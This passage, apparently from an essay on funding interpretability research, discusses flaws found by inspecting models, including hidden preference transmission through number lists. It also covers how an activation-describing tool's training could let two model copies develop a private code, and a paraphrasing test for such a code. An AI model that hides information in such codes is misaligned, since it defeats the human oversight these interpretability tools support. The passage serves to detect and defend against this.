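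For flaws that depend on training, researchers may not know which assumption to examine until someone has looked at a model. Nobody would have thought to formalise the claim that lists of numbers can't transmit a preference for owls. A funder who paid only for formalisation would miss these flaws. Access to models and time to look at odd results may be just as scarce as good definitions.

People may not always make this choice themselves. Duclaux and colleagues used AI tools for feedback on their methods, but not to propose or refine hypotheses or to set the direction of the research. Their decision doesn't show that the tools would have done those tasks badly. A model trained on both voting theory and machine learning might be good at identifying when one applies to the other. Someone would still need to judge whether its suggestion describes the tool that people actually use.

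In the meantime, funders could require the builders of each new tool to list the conditions it depends on, which would cost very little. The tool that describes activation vectors in words is a good candidate. Training rewards its descriptions for helping a second copy of the model rebuild the vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful or even interpretable. Anyone who reads the descriptions as explanations therefore assumes that the two copies use words with their ordinary meanings. A theorist can see that this reward doesn't rule out a private code, and an experimenter can test for one by paraphrasing each description and measuring how much worse the rebuilt vector becomes.
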